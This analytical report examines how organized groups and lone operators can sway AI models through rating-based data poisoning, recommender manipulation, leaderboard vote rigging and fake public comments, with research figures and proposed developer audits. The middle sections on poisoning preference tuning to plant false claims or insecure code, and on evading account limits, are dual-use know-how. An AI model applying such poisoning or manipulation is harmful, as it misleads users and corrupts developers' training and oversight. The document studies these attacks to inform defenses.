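Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, repeated the résumé test with two groups, each with its own goal. In some cases, groups that succeeded almost 100% of the time alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when both acted. Groups hurt each other even when they used different characters, not just when they attached different labels to the same one. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, suggested that the different characters may have looked too alike to the model. A campaign could therefore fail because of another campaign its members didn't know about.

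Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, added a penalty for rivals to the original bound. For a perfect model, it subtracts

ω × (A − α − β)/α

from the group's floor. Here A is the share of the data that all the groups supply together, α is this group's share, and β is the share of other groups that want the same label. The remaining term, ω, is the largest share of any other group's examples that contain this group's cue.

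Suppose the supplement sellers and a patients' charity each supply 1% of the data, all of it on the same cue but with opposite labels. The penalty is 1 × (0.02 − 0.01 − 0)/0.01 = 1, which leaves the sellers with no guarantee. If the charity supplied half as much data, the penalty would be 0.5. It would be zero if the charity wanted the same label or used an unrelated cue.

In that formula, allies do little more than avoid the penalty. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) showed that they can also pool their strength. Suppose four groups each supply 0.3% of the data, every example carries the group's cue, and they need 0.5% to overcome the ordinary data and the model's errors. Each group falls short alone, but together they supply 1.2%.

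| What the four groups do | Share that counts toward each group's success | Enough to guarantee success? |
|---|---|---|
| Attach the same label to the same cue | 1.2% | Yes |
| Work on unrelated cues | 0.3% | No |
| Attach different labels to the same cue | None, because equal rivals cancel out | No |

Ratings of the supplement warning would behave similarly. The 2,500 hostile ratings from the sellers' employees cut its approval from 60% to about 57%. If the charity's members add 2,500 favorable ratings, approval returns to about 59%, and ordinary users again decide the outcome. If a second group that dislikes warnings instead adds 2,500 more hostile ratings, approval falls to about 55%. Rivalry between groups can therefore protect the majority, as the pluralists hoped, but only on subjects where both sides are organized.

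The 2026 study also found a difference between adding an association to a model and removing one. A group adding an association can choose a cue that almost nobody uses, but to remove one it has to overcome everyone whose data supports it. By this reasoning, the sellers should find it easier to attach a flattering claim to an obscure new ingredient than to remove a warning that many users have approved.

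Battiloro and colleagues checked their formula by training two kinds of classifier on synthetic data and US Census records. With one kind, a group's success never fell below the guaranteed minimum in 60 tests, and with the other it did so only twice. But in 17 of the tests, the guarantee was too weak to be informative. The two groups together also held 30% of the data, far more than a coalition would have in a large developer's ratings. In a separate simulation with two million records, a group with a partly conflicting rival needed more than 30,000 records for a guaranteed minimum of just 10%. Because the guarantee is cautious, the group might succeed with fewer.

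### Mistakes inside a group

These calculations assume that members follow the agreed instructions exactly. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan and colleagues treated members who get the instructions wrong as a second group. They had some members insert the wrong character or put the right one in the wrong place. In some tests, those members also chose the wrong label.

A group with 0.5% of the data that made no mistakes succeeded nearly every time. When many members got both the character and the label wrong, the group's success rate fell below 60%. Mistakes in the text alone did much less damage, and larger groups usually succeeded despite them.

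A smaller coalition can do better than a larger one if its members make fewer mistakes. In a training set of 20,000 résumés, a group of 50 (0.25%) in which one member in ten made mistakes did better than a group of 100 in which four in ten did. The larger group had more members who followed the instructions, 60 against 45, so the mistaken examples did harm, presumably because they taught the model that odd characters could go with any label.

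This is consistent with Olson's view that small groups coordinate more easily, but it also helps a lone operator, who submits every example herself and so doesn't depend on others to understand her instructions.

### Sixty playlists

Recommender systems are a closer match than résumés for how the public influences a model, because they learn from what users do. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied a model that learns from users' playlists to suggest the next song. A group of fans promoted a newly released song by placing it at carefully chosen points in their own playlists, the only ones they could edit. They did not need to know the model's internal design.

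Groups with as few as 60 playlists made the system recommend the song up to 25 times as often as its frequency in the training data would suggest. Other recommendations stayed largely the same, even for the fans, so ordinary listeners would have had little reason to notice. Even a 25-fold increase can leave a song rarely recommended, because it starts from a very small base. If the song made up one in 100,000 entries in the training data, it would rise to one recommendation in 4,000.

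Baumann (2025) presented the method in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* as a way for emerging artists to get fairer treatment from streaming services. A record company could use the same method for its own artists. The sixty playlists could also belong to one person rather than sixty fans.

Karan and colleagues' study of two groups included film recommendations. Members could only give films the highest or lowest rating, and the researchers varied how similar the members' tastes were. Group size mattered more than similarity. A group promoting a film therefore gains more from adding people than from finding like-minded ones, although like-minded people may be easier to recruit.

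### Ratings on a language model

Hilel and colleagues came closest to a chatbot developer's situation, because they trained their models on ratings through preference tuning. Their hostile user could write prompts and rate the answers, but couldn't write the answers or change the training data directly.

In the 2025 version of the study, 1,000 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of targeted false answers from 32% to 73%. In the later ICLR 2026 version, the researchers report the same 73% but a starting rate of 34%. They also give a ratio of one hostile example to a hundred ordinary ones, which would mean only 100 hostile examples. Until they resolve the difference, 1,000 is the safer figure to rely on.

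The later version includes tests with other targets and other ways of measuring success.

| What the hostile ratings promoted | Hostile examples | All examples | How the researchers measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about a made-up animal | 200 | 2,000 | Multiple choice | From 5% to as much as 65% |
| Insecure computer code | 200 | 2,000 | Code the model wrote | 60% |
| False claims | 100 to 2,000 | 1,000 to 5,000 | Answers the model wrote | No lasting change |
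| False claims | 5,000 | 10,000 | Answers the model wrote | 16% |
| Claims about a made-up animal, with a second tuning method | 200 | 2,000 | Multiple choice | About 11% |

The model was much more likely to pick a false statement from two options than to produce it unprompted. Insecure code was the exception. Hilel and colleagues explained this by saying that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to make it accept something new. The second tuning method was direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers described its effects as comparable to those of the first, but 11% and 65% are far apart, so a developer's choice of method could make a large difference.

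Scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed in any of these experiments, so a developer that checked only its model's overall performance would have missed the damage.

Hilel and colleagues concluded that success depends mainly on the number of hostile examples, not their share of the data. They suggested that hostile ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other things and do little to counteract them. They also cited Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that attacks on training data need a nearly constant number of bad examples, however large the dataset. This fits the simplified form of Hardt's bound, in which ordinary examples count only if they contain the group's cue.

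The effort required depends on whether the share or the number of hostile ratings matters. Adding 1,000 hostile ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones gives one for every ten. If the share matters, matching it on ChatGPT would take about 1.6 million hostile ratings a day, using the earlier estimate of 16 million ordinary ones, and no coalition is likely to manage that. If the number matters, one person could produce 1,000 ratings in about 17 hours, at a minute each. But 10,000 ordinary examples is a tiny fraction of what a large developer collects, and the pattern may not hold at that scale.

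The study has other limits, and most of them make the attack look easier than it would be in practice. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial chatbot. The ordinary users were simulated with a public collection of rated answers, so nobody was rating answers about the made-up animal in the other direction, as 50,000 people would be for the supplement warning. The 73% comes from multiple-choice questions, while most people ask a chatbot open questions. Nobody filtered the ratings, limited how many could come from one account, or looked for repeated prompts.

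### What a coalition has that one person lacks

Hardt and colleagues assumed that each person supplies one example, so their α measures both the share of people and the share of data. They inferred that one person acting alone has almost no power. The assumption fails for ratings, because one user can rate a thousand answers. The bound still applies, but α then measures only the share of examples. One person who spends two or three days rating answers can supply the same thousand examples as a thousand members of a charity.

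A coalition's size therefore gives it no advantage in the training itself, but it may help the coalition get its ratings past the developer and keep supplying them.

**Real accounts** are the most important of these. Suppose a developer counts no more than five ratings per account on any one subject. To get a thousand ratings counted, a lone operator would need 200 accounts and would have to hide that she controls them all, while a coalition would need 200 members using their own accounts as the developer intended. Ordinary users would hardly notice the limit, since few people rate the same subject more than five times. Training with differential privacy, which restricts how much any one record can affect a model, can also weaken a group's influence, according to research that Battiloro and colleagues cite. If the developer applied the restriction to each account instead of each rating, it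 would limit the lone operator much more than a coalition with many members.

Members of a coalition also ask about the same thing in their own words, which makes their ratings look less like a campaign. This advantage has shrunk now that language models can rewrite one prompt in many ways. Varied wording also makes the training only slightly more effective. When Hilel and colleagues mixed several wordings, success rose by about 2.5% on open questions and did not rise significantly on multiple choice. And a coalition that lets members improvise may make the kind of mistakes that ruined the larger group's campaign in *Sync or Sink*.

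Persistence matters because developers retrain their models. Hilel and colleagues measured the effect of one round of tuning, and later ratings from other people could weaken that effect. A trade association can assign an employee to the job for years, while a lone operator may lose interest or lose her accounts. But she can automate much of the work, so the association's advantage also depends on whether the developer catches her.

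Whether a group is legitimate has no effect on the training, but it matters when a developer's staff investigate. They can delete a thousand ratings without much debate if they trace them to one person with 200 accounts. But if the ratings came from a kidney patients' association whose members each rated answers honestly, deleting them would silence real patients. The operators of Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, face the same difficulty when raters coordinate. The association can also write to the developer openly, so it doesn't need to rely on ratings.

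Better defenses against fake accounts would therefore turn a risk from individuals into a risk from coalitions, and Olson's question of who can organize a few hundred real people would become the important one.

### What a developer would have to disclose

Outsiders cannot currently tell which of these situations a large developer is in. Most of the missing information is simple. A developer could publish how many ratings go into each round of tuning, how many accounts they come from, and how much weight a single account can have, along with the share of ratings its filters remove and the tuning method it uses. If the most active 1% of accounts supplied half the ratings that reached training, individuals acting alone would be a serious concern even without fake accounts.

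The bound depends on how many ordinary people rate responses about a given subject, so reporting totals would not be enough. A developer with billions of ratings may have only 30 about a particular rare disease. It could report how many subjects fall below a threshold, such as 1,000 ratings from 500 accounts, and whether it uses the ratings on those subjects.

The most useful evidence would come from an experiment that only the developer can run, on a private copy of its model. The developer could invent a harmless false claim and add 1,000 ratings in favor of it to a normal batch, with its usual filters on. The ratings would come from a single account in one run, from 200 accounts under one person's control in another, and from 1,000 employees using their own accounts in a third. Staff would then ask the model open questions about the claim, since multiple-choice questions exaggerate the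 effect. They would also repeat the test with ten times as many ordinary ratings to see whether the effect depends on the number of planted ratings or their share of the total.

If only the employees' ratings changed the answers, coalitions would have an advantage that one person couldn't copy. If the ratings from the 200 accounts worked just as well, the developer would need to fix its detection of fake accounts before worrying about trade associations. If none of the ratings had any effect, organized groups would do better to spend their time on written comments and public pressure.

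Developers have a good reason to keep the details of their filters private, since a precise account would help people evade the filters. An independent auditor could instead run or check the experiment and publish only the results and the number of ratings in each run.

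## What review bombing and mass comment campaigns have achieved

Until a developer runs such an experiment, the best evidence on what coordinated input can do comes from older channels. Game and film sites let almost anyone post a score, and American government agencies invite written comments on most rules they propose. Loosely organized crowds have moved scores on the review sites. Companies and advocacy groups organized most of the comment campaigns, and agencies seem to have responded more to detailed submissions than to large numbers of comments.

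### The Last of Us Part II

Metacritic, a website that collects reviews, gives each video game a Metascore out of 100, which combines professional critics' opinions, and a user score out of 10, which averages registered users' scores. When Sony released The Last of Us Part II on 19 June 2020, its Metascore was 95. Within 12 hours it had more than 17,000 user reviews and a user score of 3.3, according to the games site Press Start. God of War, another popular game, had 12,000 reviews in total, with an average of 9.1.

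*Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo, 2021) reports that some of the angry players disliked the game's two female leads and its same-sex romance, which they saw as a political message. Some already believed that games journalists were biased. Trailers had revealed enough of the game for its opponents to prepare before the release.

It isn't clear how many of the 17,000 reviews came from people who had agreed beforehand to post them. Press Start reported that members of a Reddit forum had planned the attack, while *The Last of Us Part 2 Gets Review Bombed* mentions signs of "somewhat organized" efforts alongside honest complaints. Cantone and colleagues suspected the anonymous message board 4chan, but they relied on press coverage for the claim that people had coordinated in advance.

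Cantone and colleagues concluded that a small group of trolls had not carried out the review bombing alone, and that many existing Metacritic users had answered a call to arms. They collected 65,466 written reviews on 1 August 2020 and studied the 51,120 in English. About 79% came from accounts that had reviewed nothing else on Metacritic, which looks like a sign of fake accounts, but these newcomers gave the game a higher average score than experienced users did, 5.15 against 4.63. Only 1,722 reviews, less than 4%, were very suspicious, based on signs such as repeated text and near-identical usernames. The true number may be higher, because well-written fakes are hard to spot and Metacritic may have deleted others before August.

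A second crowd then arrived to defend the game. Low scores dominated for the first four to six days before high scores took over in the later weeks. By 22 June, Screen Rant had already counted 22,000 positive reviews and 38,000 negative ones, though its total is far above the number of written reviews by then and may include scores without text. About 70% of the English reviews gave the game 0, 1 or 10. Some people who gave it 10 wrote that it didn't deserve the score and that they were making up for the unfair ones.

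Cantone and colleagues sorted the English reviews by the words in them. A review could fall into several groups.

| What the review mentioned | Reviews | Average score | Share giving 10 | Share giving 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7,126 | 3.05 | 15% | 55% |
| LGBTQ people or themes | 5,039 | 4.20 | 24% | 43% |
| Other people's opinions or honesty | 20,060 | 5.93 | 39% | 27% |
| Graphics, story, acting and other technical matters | 36,547 | 5.06 | 30% | 34% |

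Nearly two-fifths of the reviewers were arguing with other people, including critics they thought dishonest and review bombers they thought bigoted. This was the only group in which perfect scores outnumbered the lowest ones, and it seems to have included most of the game's defenders. David Truman expected people to form an association when something threatened them. The defenders apparently responded without one, although Cantone and colleagues noted that the rising share of new accounts among the perfect scores could also point to fake accounts or a paid campaign for the game.

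The user score had recovered to about 5.7 after 40 days, still well below Metacritic's usual 7 or so. It was 5.8 when researchers wrote *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024). The attack lasted about a week, but its effect was still visible four years later because an average includes old scores unless the site removes them. Two campaigns produced the final figure, so a buyer can learn little about the game from it.

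Metacritic responded by making users wait before they could score a new game. Grothaus argued in *After Review Bombing*, on the German site MeinMMO, that the change came too late. By 2024 the wait was at least 48 hours, and Metacritic was also removing many reviews of this kind. A wait gives honest players time to try the game, but it does little to stop people who are still angry two days later.

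As with training data, attackers only have to outweigh the people who rate the same thing. Suppose ordinary players give a game 9 on average and protesters give it 0. The score falls to 5.7 once 37% of the ratings come from protesters. That takes about 23,000 protesters if 40,000 ordinary players have rated the game, but only 29 if 50 ordinary players have. Finding 29 people is easy, whereas crowds as large as the one that attacked The Last of Us Part II are rare.

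### Whether early votes change later ones

For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran a randomized experiment on a news site where users voted comments up or down. They gave some new comments an artificial first vote and left others alone. An artificial up-vote made people 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25% on average. An artificial down-vote had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to correct it.

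The Last of Us Part II partly fits this pattern, since an early wave of low scores brought out people who wanted to correct them. But the correction was incomplete, and thousands of hostile reviews covered by journalists are very different from one anonymous vote that nobody notices. The more useful lesson for an organized minority is that unearned praise may last longer than unearned blame. A company promoting its own product might gain more from a few early favorable ratings than from attacking a competitor, and it would provoke fewer people.

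### What Steam and Rotten Tomatoes did in 2019

The publisher Deep Silver agreed to sell its new game Metro Exodus for a time only through a rival to Steam, Valve's online game store. Steam users who resented the deal posted thousands of negative reviews on two older Metro games, enough to lower their ratings, according to PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs* (2019). The article named no organizer, and the unhappy customers needed none, since they all knew about the deal and which games to punish.

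In March 2019 Valve announced a rule for review bombs, which it defined as many reviews in a short time "aimed at lowering the Review Score of a game", as GameRevolution quoted it. When Valve's software detects an unusual cluster of reviews, staff look into the reasons people give. If they decide the reasons are off topic, every review from that period stops counting toward the score, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve to remove "off topic" review bombs from Steam user scores*. The reviews stay on the page, and Valve informs the game's developer.

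Honest reviews from the same period also stop counting, and GamingOnLinux (2019) reported that Valve had acknowledged this flaw. Users can switch the rule off to see a score that includes every review. Valve decided not to reopen old cases on its own initiative, according to a statement quoted by a GamingOnLinux reader.

The rule depends on the subject of the reviews, so Valve doesn't have to find out who organized them. But protesters can easily avoid it by writing about a game's graphics instead of its publisher, because those reviews are on topic whatever their motive. Cantone and colleagues saw something like this on Metacritic, where the later negative reviews relied more on technical complaints. They thought the attackers might have realized that open hostility to the game's politics was backfiring.

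Before the release of Captain Marvel, a superhero film with a female lead, users left hostile comments and low scores on its page on Rotten Tomatoes, a site that collects film reviews. From 25 February 2019 the site stopped accepting comments before a film's release, Quartz reported. It also stopped showing the share of users who wanted to see a coming film. Laughing Place's *Rotten Tomatoes Updates Audience Rating System* reports the site's explanation that visitors confused this figure with the score audiences gave after release and that unconstructive comments had increased.

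On the day the film opened, more than 50,000 user reviews appeared on Rotten Tomatoes, far too many for a new release. The site blamed a glitch. The number then fell, but the low score hardly changed (Fortune, 2019). Within a week, the site was considering asking users to prove they had seen a film before rating it (Fortune, 2019).

Some groups had claimed credit for earlier drops in the scores of Star Wars: The Last Jedi and Black Panther. Such claims are hard to check, and a group has reason to take credit for reviews it didn't organize. The campaigns lowered the scores but didn't obviously keep people away, since both films were box office hits. Nobody knows how many more tickets the films would have sold without the campaigns.

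Cantone and colleagues recommended letting people rate an item before its release and again afterward, and keeping both scores, rather than blocking early ratings. Visitors could then see how much opinion depended on expectations. A burst of new accounts would also be easier to spot before the release, when few ordinary users are signing up.

### Votes that rank AI models

Chatbot Arena is the public system most similar to a chatbot's thumbs rating. A user asks a question, two unnamed models answer, and she votes for the better answer. The site, now called Arena, combines millions of these votes into a ranking. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) noted in *Leaderboard Hacking* that such rankings affect which model people choose, how much publicity companies get and whether investors fund them. A company that makes one of the models therefore has a concentrated interest in moving it up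 a few places.

Researchers have measured how many dishonest votes it would take to change the ranking, but only on copies of the voting records, not on the live site. The main estimates come from *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), in which a team from Google and four universities used about 1.7 million real votes.

| Simulated change | Genuine votes the model already had | Dishonest votes needed | Questions asked in order to cast them |
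|---|---|---|---|
| From 2nd place to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 3rd down to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The researchers summarized their results as showing that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. That held for six of the eight such moves they simulated among the top five models, but the other two took 1,236 and 3,125. A manipulator also has to ask many more questions than she casts votes, because the site picks models at random and most pairs don't include the one she is targeting.

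Models with few genuine votes were easier to move, as with the game that only 50 people had rated. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) reduced the requirement to hundreds of new votes in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. Their estimate is far lower than the first team's because they counted every question as a vote. Fleisig and colleagues worked with a smaller public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Adding 2,000 votes raised many models two or three places, and adding 10,000 raised some by as many as 20. Each dishonest vote counts for more in a set of that size than on the live site.

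When the first team published, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. It already limited how fast people could vote and looked for bots and suspicious users, and it was adding logins and tests to tell people from machines. The team described the cost of an attack with a formula that shows whom these defenses stop:

cost = (N / m) × a + N × b + d

An attacker pays for accounts, for each action and for preparation. The number of accounts needed is the number of actions divided by the site's limit per account, rounded up. If the site allows ten actions per account and a convincing account costs $5, a lone operator needs 100 accounts to take 1,000 actions and pays $500 for them, while a company's employees already have accounts. The researchers conceded that a site could hardly stop someone with enough money to hire many real people.

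A company may also gain an advantage through its relationship with the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 2 million votes and 243 models and concluded that a few companies had received far more access to Arena's data and to private testing than the rest. LMArena, the company that ran the site, disputes this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that any model maker could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. Even by that account, a large company gets more attempts than a small one without casting false votes.

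Arena has since published its ranking software and part of its voting data, so outsiders can check its calculations, and it has kept a public log of changes to its method since July 2025. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking. If a maker tested a model privately before releasing it, the score stays preliminary until enough new votes come in. The policy contains nothing about defenses against dishonest votes, so outsiders can't tell how many it would now take to change the ranking.

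### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American agency that regulates broadband, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. These rules barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies for faster delivery to consumers (Arbel, 2021, in *New York Attorney General*). The FCC asked for public comments, received more than 22 million, and repealed the rules that December.

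Letitia James, New York's attorney general, investigated the comments and reported in May 2021 that about 18 million were fake. Two very different efforts accounted for most of the fake comments.

Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million comments in favor of repealing net neutrality rules, or about 49 cents each, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The coalition hired six marketing companies, which were supposed to offer people prizes such as gift cards for sending a comment. Instead, the companies made up the comments and signed them with the names of real people who had not agreed to it.

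Most of the coalition's money came from three of the largest American broadband companies (ITPro, *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*). The coalition spent $8.5 million on lobbying against net neutrality and worked through several separately named nonprofit groups. Executives wanted the comments to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "intellectual cover" for the repeal. The report described an effort to create the appearance of "widespread grassroots support" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021). The nonprofits also ran comment pages, but few real people used them.

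James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and returned profits, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. A coalition can therefore pay for manipulation without ordering it if it buys comments from contractors and doesn't ask where they come from.

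The other effort supported net neutrality. A 19-year-old college student in California submitted about 7.7 million comments under made-up identities, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. That was nearly as many as an industry coalition submitted with a budget of millions of dollars. Olson's small group had no advantage over one person with a computer on a channel that counted submissions and didn't check identities.

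The coalition got the repeal it wanted, but the comments probably didn't cause it. Pai already favored repeal, and executives who talk of cover are not trying to change anyone's mind. The fake comments outnumbered the roughly 4 million that may have been genuine, so the total was not a reliable measure of what Americans wanted. The public did not learn the full story until more than three years after the decision.

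### Whether agencies listen to numbers or to detail

Most mass comment campaigns are honest. An organization writes a text, and members and supporters send identical or nearly identical copies in their own names. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, examines how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handled 1,049 such campaigns in 22 rulemakings between 2012 and 2017.

The EPA responded to the vast majority of the mass comment campaigns, though it cited them less often than other comments. The content of its final rules had little consistent connection with what the campaigns asked for.

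Business commenters seem to influence agency rules more than other commenters do. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not find the same for other commenters.

Part of this gap may come from what each side asks for. A campaign typically wants an agency to adopt or drop a whole policy, which the agency may have settled before opening the comment period. A manufacturer may want three more months to comply or a different definition of a valve. In *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with a large economic impact, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They agreed to more than half of the requests for clearer wording alone, and to a significantly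 smaller share of the requests for substantive changes. Business commenters may therefore succeed because agencies favor small, well-documented requests, which businesses can afford to write, rather than because agencies favor business.

*Chapter 3 Policy Influence* examines whether public pressure campaigns can also reach agencies indirectly, through the elected officials who oversee them. Any such influence would not show up in a comparison of comments with final rules. A senator who sees 50,000 letters may call the agency, and the call may have more effect than the letters. If so, an organization can use its many members to get attention and its experts to supply the detail, which an unorganized crowd can't easily do.

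### What carries over to AI feedback

Everyone can see a sudden attack on a public score. Journalists reported the attack on The Last of Us Part II almost at once, and defenders responded. A developer's training ratings produce no public score, so if the ten supplement sellers had their employees mark down answers that carry the warning, the users who value it would see no falling number. In Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's experiment, users could correct a planted down-vote because they could see it. Hiding ratings stops people from copying planted praise, so each planted rating counts only once, but it also leaves nobody outside the company able to respond to an attack.

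The developer could look for bursts in its own ratings, as Valve does, but that would catch an angry crowd more easily than a coalition that rates steadily. The sellers' 2,500 hostile ratings, spread over a year, come to about seven a day among 137 ordinary ones. Honest complaints can also come in bursts. If an update makes a chatbot recommend the spoon for seizures, the epilepsy charity's members may all complain in the same week, and a rule that stopped counting that week's ratings would discard their warning along with any abuse.

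Valve's test of whether reviews are off topic would not transfer well either. A game store can separate the quality of a game from a quarrel with its publisher. When people object to how a chatbot talks about abortion or religion, their values are the topic, so the developer can't dismiss their ratings as irrelevant without taking a side. It would have to judge whether the accounts and opinions are real. Proof of use, which Rotten Tomatoes considered, is less of a problem because a thumbs rating is attached to a conversation that took place, though the user may not have meant the rating.

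How long a campaign's effect lasts depends on how long the host keeps using the submissions. Metacritic still includes scores from June 2020 in its averages, whereas a chatbot developer may or may not reuse old ratings when it retrains its models.

The older cases also suggest which groups should use which channel. Ratings depend on numbers, so the people who attacked the game didn't need a good argument. A developer that reads comments for their reasons will probably respond more like the EPA did. The epilepsy charity would probably achieve more with 30 examples of dangerous answers and a neurologist's correction than with 20,000 copies of one letter, and the sellers would do better to submit their new recipe than a petition. This gives organizations with expert staff an advantage over even a large, sincere crowd.

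A developer could lose that distinction without meaning to. If it received a million comments, it might have a model sort them by theme and report how many people raised each one, and the number of commenters would matter again. Because language models can vary the wording, the comments need not look like a campaign. Cantone and colleagues expected the same problem with reviews.

Unlike AI companies, American agencies are also legally required to consider relevant comments and explain their final rules. People harmed by a rule can ask a court to overturn it. OpenAI can adopt a good suggestion the same day or ignore ten thousand of them, and a commenter whose argument it ignores can't challenge that in court. A well-argued comment is therefore probably less likely to get an answer from an AI developer than the research on rulemaking suggests.

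## Who gets in through trusted flaggers and stakeholder councils

Social media companies in the European Union have less freedom than AI developers to ignore what outsiders send them, because the law requires them to decide promptly when trusted flaggers report illegal posts. Trusted flaggers are organizations that national regulators certify under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Fake accounts are useless in a channel that admits organizations instead of counting people, but whoever chooses the organizations could help people who would otherwise go unheard or favor groups that already have staff and lawyers.

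### How Article 22 works

The legal scholar Jacob van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Article 22 Digital Services Act*, explains how the system operates.

1. An organization applies to the regulator that enforces the DSA in its own country. Individuals can't apply.
2. It must show that it is expert at finding and reporting illegal content, that it is independent of every platform, and that it reports carefully, accurately and objectively.
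3. The regulator certifies it for particular subjects, such as scams or illegal speech. The status holds throughout the EU.
4. Platforms must give priority to its reports on those subjects and decide on them "without undue delay".
5. At least once a year it publishes the number of its reports, sorted by platform, type of content and the platform's response. It also explains how it stays independent.

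Platforms must review trusted flaggers' reports first, but they can disagree with them, and Article 22 sets no deadline in hours. Flaggers can't delete anything themselves. Priority applies only within a flagger's certified area, so a group certified for illegal speech waits in the ordinary queue when it reports animal cruelty.

If a flagger sends many inaccurate or poorly supported reports, the platform can tell the regulator, which may investigate, suspend the flagger during the investigation and then revoke its status. The platform can also suspend a flagger that often sends manifestly unfounded reports. A user whose post is removed can complain to the platform, go to an independent dispute body or sue, but van de Kerkhof points out that the platform doesn't have to tell the user that a trusted flagger reported the post.

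The independence test concerns only ties to platforms, so a trade association representing a concentrated commercial interest can pass it. Coimisiún na Meán's *Trusted flaggers*, a page by the Irish regulator, lists industry federations and trade associations among the bodies that may apply, along with charities and trade unions. The main safeguard against commercial interests is that flaggers can use the priority channel only for illegal content. The supplement sellers' association could use the status to report counterfeit pills but not to weaken a lawful warning.

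### The bodies on the Commission's list

On 28 April 2026 the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* listed 71 bodies from 21 of the 27 member states, with none from Spain or Poland. Most cover several subjects, so the figures in the table below overlap. The table leaves out some subjects.

| Subject | Certified bodies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal speech | 25 | HateAid (Germany), ZARA (Austria) |
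| Scams and fraud | 25 | Central Bank of Ireland, the Estonian banks' association |
| Intellectual property | 23 | Stichting BREIN (Netherlands), Kopjra (Italy) |
| Protection of children | 23 | ECPAT Sweden, Child Focus (Belgium) |
| Animal welfare | 1 | IFAW France |

Olson's theory predicts only part of this list. As many bodies are certified to protect children as to protect copyright and trademarks, even though children can't form an association. Rights holders are a clear example of a concentrated interest, and some of the bodies certified in their field are companies rather than associations. The Lithuanian branch of CropLife, which represents pesticide makers, is on the list for illegal products.

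The number of bodies is a poor measure of influence, because some handle far more material than others. The French association Point de Contact judged 45,086 pieces of content illegal in 2025, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026). HateAid, a German non-profit that advises victims of online abuse, sent 420 reports in its first seven months as a flagger.

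### What a place costs

Certification brings no money. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed representatives of seven flaggers for *There is literally zero funding*. One said the application took six to seven months and more than 200 hours of work, or five weeks full-time for one person. HateAid's application took eight months. Another interviewee knew of organizations that didn't apply because nobody would pay them for the work.

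The work continues after certification, and a platform can make it harder while still complying with Article 22. A flagger has to find the content, save evidence, write the legal argument, record when it sent each report and chase the reply. Meta accepted only 20 web addresses at a time. Another platform sent one flagger a link that worked for an hour and accepted ten addresses. According to HateAid's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), TikTok allowed 200 characters for naming the law and 400 for explaining how the post broke it, and YouTube's form for flaggers didn't accept reports about individual comments.

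The 200-hour figure is one organization's estimate. Sekwenz and her colleagues heard from about 15% of the flaggers then certified, and they didn't interview platforms or regulators. Still, it is plausible that, as they conclude, causes with resources will gain a representative and others will be left behind. An established organization can pay for the application from a budget it raised for something else, as Olson's by-product theory implies, but a new group has no such budget. Sekwenz and her colleagues also worried that the public might think the DSA had solved the problem for everyone.

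Article 22 does make it easier to become a trusted flagger on many platforms. Before it, an organization had to win over each platform separately, and some platforms, such as X, had no program to join. Now one certification binds every platform the article covers. Van de Kerkhof expected this to help smaller organizations that had struggled to get a platform's attention.

People outside an organization can benefit too. About 85% of HateAid's reports came from its work with victims, and one concerned a woman whose former partner had spread intimate pictures of her online. She got a lawyer's argument and priority handling without organizing anyone. This is the best evidence that certified bodies can offset the advantage that organized groups have, although they help only people whose problem falls within a certified body's subject area.

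### Speed and accuracy

According to HateAid's report for June to December 2025, platforms removed 64.5% of the content HateAid flagged and never announced a decision on about a quarter of its reports. When they did decide whether content was illegal, they agreed with HateAid 91% of the time.

| Platform | Reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 182 | Removed 172, and handled 73% within 24 hours |
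| X | 73 | Removed 48 of the 62 it decided on, and sent 77% of its replies within an hour |
| Pornography sites | 103 | Replied to 16 and removed 15 |

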